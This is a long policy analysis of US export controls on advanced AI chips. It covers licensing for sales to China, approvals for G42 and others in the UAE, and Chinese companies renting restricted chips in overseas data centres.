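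The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in any party to the sale. It checks that the chips' processing performance, memory and connection speeds do not exceed the figures in the licence application. This should stop an exporter from shipping a more powerful chip as an H200, but the test does not check who will use the chips. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another laboratory.

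The limit of half the US volume applies to each product separately, so there is no overall ceiling on China's purchases. BIS measures it in total computing power, counting from the product's launch to the date of the application. If US customers had received 800,000 H200s and China 390,000, the limit would allow this order of 10,000 but not one of 11,000. AMD's competing chip, the MI325X, has its own limit. A product's allowance stops growing once US customers have switched to its successor.

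The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any US customer's order for its advanced chips, not just orders for H200s. It has to show that making the chips for China will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for the United States. These conditions mainly protect American buyers, but they could block an otherwise eligible sale to China when supply is tight.

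BIS also asks for detailed information about users. The Chinese company must describe its physical security and its know-your-customer checks, which have to prevent military users and other prohibited parties from accessing the chips remotely. If the company rents out computing power, the exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users that are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. Group D:5 covers more places, including Myanmar. For a Chinese cloud provider with thousands of domestic customers, the list of users would still be very long, and many of them may not have signed up when the exporter applies.

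Cloud providers also may not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to users that the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. Weights are the numbers that a model learns during training and that are needed to run it. Many Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would make this difficult for models trained on chips that a cloud provider obtained under the policy. It would also be hard to enforce, because a published model does not show which chips its developer used.

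The public record shows little about how much trade the policy has produced. BIS predicted about 100 additional licence applications a year, but that figure covers applications, not approvals, and one application can be for a hundred chips or a hundred thousand. US law generally treats information about individual licences as confidential. A licence also does not prove that chips were delivered, because the buyer can cancel or the Chinese government can discourage the import. Evidence about deliveries would have to come from company accounts, customs data or the buyers.

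### The risk that approval goes stale

The main benefit of advance approval is certainty. A company building a data centre has to commit to land, power and financing long before most of its servers arrive. If the company knows it may receive chips, banks can lend against the project and suppliers can plan production. BIS also benefits, because it can study ten large operators in depth instead of rushing through hundreds of applications. In return for approval, it can ask for customer lists and inspections, which it could not easily demand from a company that needed no licence.

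An approval can also be a mistake from the start, or become one later. Suppose BIS approves an operator with 40 customers, none of them Chinese. A year later, a new reseller rents a third of the operator's capacity and passes it on to a developer in Beijing. The operator may report the reseller accurately and never learn about the developer. A licence for 2,000 chips limits the mistake to that number before the exporter has to apply again, but under an open-ended approval chips can keep arriving until somebody notices, unless its conditions limit the quantity.

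Case-by-case licensing does not fully solve this problem. BIS reviews a licence application once, but the chips may remain in use for five years or more. The January 2026 rule requires exporters to list intended remote users when they apply, and BIS reserves the right to check the list. The rule does not require regular updates after delivery, though an individual licence might. Data Center VEU status required a new customer list every six months for as long as the status lasted. Once a data centre has received all its chips, BIS would have more current information under an advance approval with regular reporting than under a series of careful licences without it.

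Companies face the opposite risk, that BIS will withdraw an approval they rely on. The clearest example involves chip factories in China, not AI data centres. In October 2023, BIS gave the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix broad VEU permission to bring US chipmaking equipment into their Chinese plants. In August 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw the permission at the end of the year. The decision also covered a plant in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought from Intel, and TSMC lost VEU status for its Nanjing plant.

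BIS called the companies' status a loophole that put US manufacturers at a disadvantage, but did not accuse the companies of breaking the conditions. It said it intended to license what the existing plants needed to keep operating, but not expansion or technology upgrades. It expected the change to add about 1,000 licence applications a year, which gives some idea of how much work the scheme had saved. The US government later gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC annual licences for 2026, so permission that had been open-ended now had to be renewed every year.

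Withdrawing VEU status would affect a data centre differently from a chip factory, which needs a constant supply of parts and materials. Installed servers can run for years with modest repairs, so an operator that lost its status could probably continue to serve its existing customers, provided that the terms of the withdrawal let it use the chips it had. But it could not expand without licences, and that could ruin it if it had borrowed money on the assumption that it would double in size.

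The government's threat to withdraw approval is also weaker than it looks. Once an ally has built its AI services around an approved operator, cutting that operator off would hurt the ally, its citizens and the US companies that supply it, so officials may overlook violations. BIS could make the threat more credible by approving chips in stages, with each delivery depending on accurate reports about the last one. It could also require a new review when an operator changes owners or a single customer takes more than a set share of its capacity. Operators would have less certainty under these measures, but BIS could respond to a problem without shutting down the whole data centre. The same trade-off arises when BIS approves companies by name, as it did in the United Arab Emirates in July 2026.

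## Approval of named companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Since October 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to most buyers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. The US government has let a few companies there receive chips under company-specific terms. The most important is G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, whose subsidiary Core42 provides cloud computing. Fortune (2023) names Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, as G42's chairman and controlling shareholder. G42's Saudi counterpart is Humain, a government-backed company.

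### How G42 and Humain got their first approvals

G42 began by distancing itself from Chinese suppliers. In December 2023, Fortune reported that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had promised to phase out purchases of servers and other data-centre equipment from the Chinese technology company Huawei. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. According to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, Microsoft said that a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments backed the deal. Microsoft also gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology.

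In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the US and UAE governments announced a plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) puts the capacity of the whole campus at 2.5 million AI processors. According to *American National Security For Sale*, a report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic minority, a preliminary agreement would have let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, including 100,000 for G42.

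Exports still required licences, which BIS granted slowly. In October 2025, the US government approved exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reported that the approval followed an Emirati promise of matching investments in the United States.

In November, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* approved G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then among Nvidia's most powerful chips. Business Recorder valued that many chips at about $1 billion. The limit was roughly a third of the annual number in G42's preliminary agreement and less than 6% of the 600,000 Nvidia chips that Humain planned to buy. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the statement did not list.

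Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) adds that the department reportedly authorised the sales only after pressing the UAE to honour its investment pledges. The approvals therefore can't be read purely as a judgement that the chips would be safe. Deliveries lagged behind the approvals. Humain received at least some chips in December 2025, but only a "first batch" of undisclosed size had reached G42 by July 2026.

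### The UAE rule of July 2026

On July 10, 2026, BIS gave G42 and several other recipients a standing approval in place of individual licences. The Federal Register published the full rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, on July 14.

The EAR sort countries into groups that help determine what exporters can send them without a licence. BIS moved the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4, which cover concerns about chemical and biological weapons and missile technology, to A:5, a favoured group that includes India, South Korea and many European countries. Exporters to A:5 countries can normally use License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). It lets them ship many sensitive goods, including some military items, without individual licences if they meet its conditions.

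The UAE left country group D:4 but kept the licence requirement that had come with it, as Squire Patton Boggs explains. Leaving the group would otherwise have opened the UAE to almost unrestricted chip sales, because BIS was then enforcing the licence requirement for the strongest chips only in certain D groups, with an exemption for A:5 countries, and under the headquarters test. Neither would have covered an ordinary Emirati company. BIS therefore stated that it would keep enforcing the requirement for the UAE, and it named the country in the separate requirement for weaker chips.

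A supplier needs no licence under these requirements if the ultimate consignee (the final recipient of the shipment) and all end users have approval for chips and are on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence | STA | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
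| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| Other companies | No, unless BIS adds them | No, unless BIS adds them | Not applicable |

The approval for government agencies does not extend to state-owned corporations, contractors or recipients of government grants. G42 and Core42 are the only Emirati companies on the list, although Just Security writes that "state-backed Emirati companies like G42" can now buy millions of chips. The state oil company, for example, would still need a supplier with a licence.

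The condition about end users matters most when companies share a data centre. Suppose an Emirati bank buys 50 servers and installs them in G42's building. The bank is an end user that is not on the list, so the supplier needs a licence. If G42 buys the same servers and rents their computing power to the bank, the supplier probably doesn't need one. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item, and a cloud customer receives no hardware. BIS did not explain in the rule how it would treat cloud customers.

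The rule does not limit how many chips an approved company can buy or require the twice-yearly customer reports that came with Data Center VEU status. BIS expected it to remove the need for only about 50 licence applications a year, though some of those could have been very large.

Approval does not override the licence requirements in Part 744 of the EAR, which depend on who will use an item and for what. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that General Prohibition 10 still applies too. A supplier that knew G42 was about to pass servers to a Chinese military buyer could not rely on the list.

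Other companies operating in the UAE can ask BIS to add them. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy could each veto an applicant under the VEU scheme, but they have no formal role in the new procedure.

### How the rule treats US companies and MGX

The eight US companies have the best terms of any commercial buyers. Their approval covers their subsidiaries and does not expire, and they can use STA to bring in equipment for building data centres, such as thermal imaging cameras. A US cloud company outside this group must apply or find suppliers with licences, even if it competes with Amazon or Microsoft.

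Five of the eight companies (Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) had been negotiating to become tenants of the Abu Dhabi campus, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025). If they own and run the servers there and G42 only provides the building, they can probably rely on their own approvals. The tenants might then still receive chips even if G42 lost its own status, but G42 could no longer buy chips for itself unless its suppliers obtained licences.

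In the introduction to the rule, BIS also wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment firm, for semiconductors and servers bound for the UAE. Steptoe notes that MGX is not an approved entity, so its suppliers still need licences. BIS gave no reason for singling out the firm.

### G42's deadline to become American

G42 and Core42 lose their approval on April 6, 2027, according to both the introduction and the binding text of the rule in the Federal Register. That is 270 days after the rule took effect on July 10, 2026. Law firms differ on the date. Steptoe also gives April 6, but *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives April 10, possibly because that is 270 days after the rule was published on July 14.

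In the introduction, BIS wrote that the two companies will have to apply for renewed approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by the deadline. Morgan Lewis points out that BIS did not define the phrase. It could mean registering in the United States, moving their headquarters there, selling a majority of their shares to Americans, or some combination. The binding note does not mention nationality and makes the approval expire on April 6 "absent subsequent notice by BIS". Under a literal reading, G42 could complete a sale to American investors and still lose its status if BIS did not publish a notice in time.

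After expiry, suppliers would have to apply for licences again to sell chips to G42. The rule does not require G42 to give up chips it has already received, but G42 could no longer count on getting chips for the later buildings of its campus.

On September 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. According to The Next Web's account of the report, another option was to establish a new company in the United States, and G42 had made no final decision. A G42 representative declined to comment on confidential discussions. According to AGBI, a Gulf business publication, Bloomberg had reported two days earlier on talks to raise billions of dollars from outside investors. No deal appears to have followed by early December, four months before the deadline.

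G42 already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake. Emirati officials have reportedly promised to make it mostly American-owned, which Just Security says would give the US government greater oversight of the company. BIS can amend the list and no company has a right to stay on it, so The Next Web overstates the effect when it argues that American ownership would convert "a licence into a property right". A change of owner also would not reveal who uses the chips. American directors would have more to fear from US prosecutors, but they would still depend on G42's staff to identify its customers.

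### Saudi Arabia and the wider partnership programmes

The July rule does not cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain still depends on licences. It plans to develop data centres there with xAI, including a 500-megawatt one, but xAI's place on the UAE list does not make it easier to get chips for a Saudi site. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template if Washington offers similar treatment to other Gulf states. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for such treatment.

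Both countries can also take part in the American AI Exports Program, a broader US effort that President Trump established by executive order in July 2025. It supports "full-stack" packages, in which US companies offer foreign customers chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications together. The order directs US agencies to help selected packages, for example with loans and loan guarantees, so a foreign government could get a complete system on better financial terms. Morgan Lewis notes that the order requires the packages to comply with export controls. A supplier that needs a licence for the chips still needs one when it sells them as part of a package.

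Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries that aims to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals to finished chips. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) dates the group's launch to December 12, 2025, and lists Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and the United Kingdom among the first participants. By late February, the signatories also included the UAE, Qatar, India and Greece, according to The Star's *US warns of deep distrust even as officials seek stable China ties* (2026). The group gives members a forum to coordinate supply chains and economic security with Washington.

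Membership may help a government negotiate better terms, but it does not exempt exporters from any licence requirement. The UAE had already joined when BIS decided in July to keep requiring licences for most buyers there. Singapore was among the first participants, yet in November BIS added it to the countries where advanced chips need a licence.

### What G42 says protects the chips

G42 keeps advanced US chips in what it calls its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security controls that it says it developed under the guidance of the US and UAE governments. G42 described the main controls in a February 2026 announcement. Semafor had reported further details in October 2025, relying heavily on the company as a source.

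Semafor reports that G42 built its UAE data centres with hardware made only in Western countries, to avoid hidden Chinese access. The servers are physically separate from systems such as cameras and cooling, so an attacker who breaks into a cooling controller should not be able to reach the servers from there. G42 encrypts the computing part of its data centres to FIPS 140-2, a US federal standard for cryptographic equipment. Encryption can keep outsiders from reading data, but it does not control which customers get an account.

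G42 also controls who can enter the buildings and log in to the systems. It says these controls align with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security measures, which is a weaker claim than saying an auditor found that G42 meets them. The company screens staff, visitors and customers, and it does not allow Chinese nationals to work at the sites. The customer checks matter more for preventing Chinese companies from renting chips remotely, because a ban on Chinese employees would not stop them.

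Monitoring is meant to catch misuse by customers who pass the checks. G42 logs activity and watches for changes in computing load that might mean a customer is training a model large enough to raise security concerns. A large training run typically keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, while the load from a chatbot rises and falls with the number of people using it. G42 could detect a training run from its load without reading the customer's data, but it would still need to know who the customer was.

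The remaining measures were only plans in February 2026. G42 announced its "intent to develop and implement" a framework that would verify the location of chips, track computing work cryptographically and give regulators a continuous view of both, which it calls a Common Operating Picture. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that G42 had "agreed to build" the system. Helberg called it a voluntary pilot. The UAE Embassy in Washington has since written that the system "gives US partners continuous, verifiable visibility", but neither G42's announcement nor Helberg's testimony shows that it is already operating.

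Outsiders mostly have only G42's word that its controls work as it describes. US officials know the controls well enough to have approved exports twice, which is some evidence, but the investment pledges and the military relationship also influenced those decisions. Microsoft's audits could provide a better test if it published the results. Senate Banking Democrats also object to letting G42 run the framework, because the company could set standards that suit its own chip purchases.

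The July rule does not mention the Regulated Technology Environment. Under the November 2025 authorisation, G42 had to meet security and reporting requirements to get its chips. The list imposes no such requirements on new purchases, so it is unclear how much of the environment G42 must maintain by law and how much it maintains so that BIS will renew its approval.

### Past links to China

The most serious allegation against G42 predates its break with Chinese suppliers. *Notes from the UAE* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025) reports that US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had allegedly provided Huawei with technology that the Chinese military later used to extend the range of air-to-air missiles. G42 had also held stakes in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Senate Banking Democrats cite reporting that G42 tried to obscure its ties to Beijing by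 moving its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm. Fortune reported in May 2025 that some Pentagon officials doubted G42 would ever fully separate from China.

G42 says it has changed. According to Semafor, it cut its business ties with Chinese companies in November 2023, and its executives have long said that they protect American data. Helberg told Congress that, after thorough due diligence, the ties to China were gone to the best of his knowledge. He said the UAE had worked to address US concerns about particular transactions involving China, and that similar concerns arise with the "vast majority of US partners". In July 2026, Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, called some of the commentary on the new rule "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

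These accounts are compatible, because a company could have passed technology to Huawei before 2022 and stopped by 2024. The allegation still affects how far G42 can be trusted, since its current promises depend on the same controlling shareholder. BIS can do its own checks through an export control officer it keeps in the UAE, and it says it works closely with local authorities to prevent diversion.

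### Political conflicts of interest

Critics also question why the administration was so generous. According to Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, four days before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025. At least $187 million reportedly went to Trump family entities up front. MGX later used World Liberty's digital currency, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Peng Xiao joined World Liberty's board while running G42.

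When BIS promised MGX favourable treatment in July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify, as *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported. At the February hearing, Helberg had already rejected the suggestion of a trade. He said it assumed that the UAE had received technology it could not otherwise have obtained, and that this was untrue because the United States wants to export AI chips.

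BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives other reasons for the rule: the country's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support in the war with Iran and its commitment to preventing diversion. BIS also said the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its AI spending at home with investment in the United States. These reasons could explain an upgrade for the country as a whole, but they do not explain why BIS named one investment firm.

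The Next Web notes that no authority has found improper conduct. The timing of the payments doesn't prove that they influenced the decisions, and the Democratic report comes from the president's opponents. But officials who decide which companies to trust need to show that they apply the same test to everyone, which is hard when they make a promise to one firm without stating their reasons. Such a promise is also fragile, because a future administration that regards the approvals as favours could withdraw them, whatever G42's compliance record.

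### Remote use by Chinese customers

Just Security's main security objection concerns remote access to the chips. Conditions in export licences previously limited Chinese remote access to UAE data centres, but those licences no longer apply to the approved companies, and the July rule did not replace the limits. A Chinese developer could try to rent capacity from G42, and the rule would not require a supplier to report the customer.

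G42 points to its screening and monitoring as safeguards. Serving Chinese customers would also put the renewal of its approval at risk, so it has a strong reason to refuse them until at least April 2027. A permanent approval would weaken that incentive unless BIS attached conditions. In November 2026, BIS set a worldwide limit on the computing power that operators can provide to Chinese customers, which addressed at least part of the problem. By then, Chinese companies were already renting restricted chips in several other countries.

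## How Chinese companies rented restricted chips in other countries

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent chips abroad that it could not import. The largest known deals involve Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. These chips are too powerful even for the case-by-case licences that BIS began to offer for sales to China in January 2026, which have a TPP limit of 21,000. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. A developer in Shanghai had almost no chance of buying one lawfully, but it could use thousands of them remotely in Jakarta or Osaka without anyone needing a licence.

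### Why the EAR did not cover renting

In October 2008, a company asked BIS whether the EAR applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied in an advisory opinion that selling computing power is a service outside the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. A customer in Beijing sends its data to a server in another country and gets the results back, while the server stays where it is. The provider would still be exporting if it sent the customer controlled software or unpublished technical manuals.

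BIS added that the provider does not become the exporter of what the customer produces and need not ask about its customers' nationality. The main exception was that a US person still needed a licence for a service that it knew would directly help with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. But the company had told BIS that it could not see what its customers ran, so it would rarely have known about such uses.

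BIS applied the same reasoning to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). It concluded that a foreign user who uses a program on a US server without downloading it does not receive an export. DeButts (2014), a lawyer, counted this as BIS's third opinion on cloud services and thought it completed the legal guidance for companies selling online software abroad.

The central argument of BIS's 2009 opinion applies equally to a building full of AI servers reserved for one customer, since that customer also receives no hardware. BIS could have tried to argue that the opinion did not cover such a building, because it was written about loosely connected computers shared by many customers and warned that different facts could lead to different obligations. The law firm Wiley concluded in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026)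 that, before the November rule, US export controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to users in countries where shipping the chips would require a licence.

BIS had narrowed this freedom slightly in May 2025, when it warned about training models for Chinese customers if the models had weapons or military-intelligence uses. The warning, which BIS (2025) called an update to its earlier opinions, covered only training, so it did not apply to a Chinese company that rented chips to run a finished model.

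### Renting servers an operator already had

In the simplest arrangement, a Chinese company rented servers that an operator had already installed or ordered. In June 2025, The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* described a Beijing technology company that took over a lease of 200 AI servers in Malaysia. The data centre had set them aside for an American cloud company. At eight chips each, the servers would hold 1,600 chips.

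The newspaper also reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia that March with hard drives full of data for building AI models, and planned to take the finished models back to China. Carrying drives can be faster than sending large amounts of data online. A petabyte, or a million gigabytes, takes about three months to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying the report, according to Fortune (2025). Under the US chip controls, the trip was lawful if the servers had reached Malaysia lawfully and the models had no weapons or military-intelligence use.

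Two of China's largest technology companies, Alibaba and TikTok's owner ByteDance, also trained models abroad. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* found them using Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres to do so, according to the South Korean news report *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다* (황, 2026).

### Operators that bought chips for a Chinese customer

Few operators have thousands of new chips idle, so a large customer may have to commit to renting chips before the operator orders them. The local operator then owns the chips and is listed as the buyer on the export documents. Because it is not a Chinese company, it passes the headquarters test even if a single Chinese customer will use every chip. Three such deals are fairly well documented, although the accounts rely partly on unnamed sources.

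| Chinese customer | Operator that owns the chips | Location | Chips | Reported value | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison | Jakarta, Indonesia | 2,304 Blackwell chips | About $100 million for the servers | AI for finance and health |
| Tencent (not confirmed) | Datasection | Osaka, Japan, and Sydney, Australia | A large share of 5,000 B200s and 10,000 B300s | More than $1.2 billion in contracts | Not disclosed |
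| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s, planned in March 2026 | More than $2.5 billion for the hardware | AI research outside China and services for customers worldwide |

#### INF Tech in Indonesia

INF Tech is a Shanghai start-up founded by Qi Yuan, an American citizen who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that traced how INF Tech got access to the chips. Nvidia sold them to Aivres, a server maker in California. Aivres sold 32 racks, with 72 chips each, to Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, which had installed them in Jakarta by October 2025.

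Aivres had reportedly found INF as a customer before Indosat agreed to buy, so the supplier knew who would use the chips. Lawyers still considered the deal legal. Fudan University representatives reportedly took part in the negotiations, but only INF signed the contract. None of INF, Indosat or the university was on the Entity List.

PC Gamer reports that a third of Aivres's parent company belongs to Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers. That stake is below the 50% threshold in the suspended Affiliates Rule, which in any case applies to foreign companies. The chips stayed in Jakarta, although PC Gamer writes that they "made their way to China".

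INF said that it did no military research and complied with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said that American and Chinese customers went through the same regulatory checks. According to Fudzilla, Sinha added that INF never gets physical access to the chips. INF did not need physical access to train a model, so this point addresses only the concern that the chips might be smuggled out.

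#### Tencent in Japan and Australia

Datasection, a Tokyo company, moved from marketing services into AI infrastructure in 2024. In July 2025, it announced that it would buy 625 servers with 5,000 B200s for a site in Osaka. Datasection (2025) said it was building the cluster at the request of a potential client, "one of the world's largest cloud service providers". In December it agreed to buy another 1,250 servers, with 10,000 B300s, for Sydney.

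The *Financial Times*, as quoted by Wccftech, and *Barron's* both identified the client as Tencent, the Chinese internet company. When asked, Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, replied, "I don't say yes; I don't say no" (quoted by Asianet Newsable). The evidence for Tencent's role is good but not conclusive.

Tencent reportedly dealt with Datasection through a third party. Datasection's *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025) names its business partner NowNaw Japan as the channel for the Osaka order. A supplier that asked for Datasection's contracts might therefore have found only a Japanese customer.

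Datasection began service under the first of three large agreements in September 2025, and its revenue for the financial year ending in March 2026 grew about elevenfold to ¥33.6 billion, according to Envalith. w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* reports that late deliveries delayed the Sydney site, and that sales were about 10% below the company's revised forecast. Datasection was still planning further clusters of 5,000 chips each near Tokyo and in Bangkok.

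#### ByteDance in Malaysia

ByteDance's arrangement with Aolani Cloud is much larger than the other two. Aolani had been leasing ByteDance servers with H100s, an older Nvidia chip, since February 2025. In March 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two companies planned to install about 500 racks of Blackwell chips, again supplied by Aivres. According to Reuters' summary of the report, ByteDance wanted the computing power for AI research and development outside China and to meet growing demand from customers worldwide.

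Aolani was founded only in late 2023 and has a holding company in the Cayman Islands. It told the newspaper that it had about $100 million worth of hardware, so the planned purchase was worth about 25 times as much as its existing equipment. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* notes that it was unclear who was paying. If ByteDance provided most of the money in advance, Aolani's ownership would be something of a formality. But the headquarters test applied to the company that received the chips, which was Aolani.

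Aolani was also a top-tier Nvidia cloud partner. Nvidia said its operations, finance and compliance teams had to clear every cloud partner before it received products. Those teams checked whether the sale was legal, and the law allowed Aolani to serve ByteDance. ByteDance was reportedly considering another 7,000 or more B200s in Indonesia.

### The doubt over Chinese companies' own subsidiaries

A Chinese group could also set up a subsidiary abroad. If the subsidiary only rented computing power, the reasoning of the 2009 opinion applied to it as to any other customer. If it wanted its own servers, the supplier had needed a licence since November 2023 under the headquarters test, and BIS would probably refuse the licence. After May 2025, however, some exporters were no longer sure how the rules treated subsidiaries that wanted their own servers.

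The doubt arose because BIS was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule, which had incorporated the headquarters test for the strongest chips (3A090.a) but not for the class below them (3A090.b). Someone reading the rules literally could conclude that a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia still needed a licence for the weaker chips but not for the stronger ones.

This would have been a strange result, which BIS had never said it intended. Baker McKenzie (2026) considers that the announcement effectively restored the 2023 test. Still, a company with a purchase order for several thousand chips stood to gain from the more convenient reading. No such purchase appears to have become public, so it is hard to say how much hardware Chinese subsidiaries obtained this way.

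BIS settled the question on Sunday, May 31, 2026, with guidance confirming that the headquarters test had applied all along in every country outside the United States. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) calls the weekend release rare.

BIS also let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using their existing chips. Hogan Lovells (2026) reads this as covering even chips that a data centre may have received without the necessary licence. General Prohibition 10 could otherwise have prevented operators from using those chips.

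The relief does not cover new purchases. For example, if a Chinese-owned data centre in Johor had bought 1,000 servers in late 2025 and counted as a bona fide operator, it could keep running them, but its supplier would need a licence to supply another. BIS did not say whether a Chinese-owned operator could count as bona fide. Baker McKenzie advises operators to reassess their position whenever they take on clients or add capacity.

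Baker McKenzie also points out that BIS left open an older question about whether a company can have more than one "ultimate parent". The guidance uses the singular in one place and the plural in another. If more than one is possible, a joint venture owned equally by a Chinese and a Malaysian group would need a licence because of its Chinese owner; otherwise, somebody would have to decide which of the two groups was the ultimate parent.

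The guidance did not address companies that only rented servers, so a Chinese subsidiary in Johor that could not get a licence for 1,000 servers could still rent that many from a Malaysian company nearby.

### Whether renting is safer than owning

A company that owns a chip can use it for anything, including military work, until it breaks, whereas a company that rents one loses access when the operator or a government ends the arrangement. BIS could do little about chips in Shanghai, but in November 2026 it restricted the rental of the same chips in other countries. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that BIS gave data centres that already served Chinese customers above a certain size 90 days to get a licence.

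The threat of losing access works better against companies that run models than against those that train them. A company that serves millions of users on rented chips must find other chips as soon as its access ends, but a training run produces a file that the developer can keep. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Once an engineer has flown home with the drive, the operator cannot recover the model by cancelling the contract.

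Critics of renting argue that computing power is the very thing the controls are supposed to deny, so it makes little difference who owns the servers. How far this is true depends on the size of the deal. The Diffusion Rule used 10²⁶ training operations as its threshold for controlling the weights of unpublished models. In the racks that Aolani planned to buy, each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. If the 36,000 chips ran at 40% of that speed, which is realistic for a large training run, they would reach the threshold after about 32 days:

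36,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.8 million seconds

INF's 2,304 chips would need about 500 days. INF could use them to develop specialised models or adapt existing ones, but hardly to keep up with the leading laboratories. The objection is therefore much stronger against ByteDance's arrangement than against INF's.

The chips' foreign owners are supposed to provide some control in the meantime. An operator can refuse a suspicious customer, keep records and make sure nobody removes the servers. This protection fails if the operator is dishonest, as US officials suspect Megaspeed in Singapore is. Even an honest operator can see little of what its customers run. Critics also worry that the Chinese government could compel any Chinese company to share its capacity or models with the military.

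Operators may also be unwilling to police a customer that provides much of their revenue. 황 reports that DayOne, a Singaporean data-centre company, earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, which Reuters believed to be ByteDance. Its two largest customers together accounted for 84.3%. In October it secured a further $3.67 billion in financing to expand in Johor. A company with those debts is unlikely to look hard for reasons to turn away its main customer. In practice, the power to cut off a Chinese customer lies mostly with the US government.

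Money is also the main argument for renting. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that the export rules by design "allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries", and that winning business from those clouds would bring tens of billions of dollars and well-paid jobs to the United States. Host countries benefit as well. Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that some of the projects depend on demand from Chinese companies.

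These figures overstate the gain if the chips would have sold anyway. When chips are scarce, a Chinese customer may just replace another customer. The 200 servers in Malaysia that went to a Beijing company had been meant for an American cloud company. If the American company still wanted them, the Chinese lease added nothing to Nvidia's sales and took capacity from a US competitor. If the American company had already pulled out, the lease kept the data centre's servers from sitting idle.

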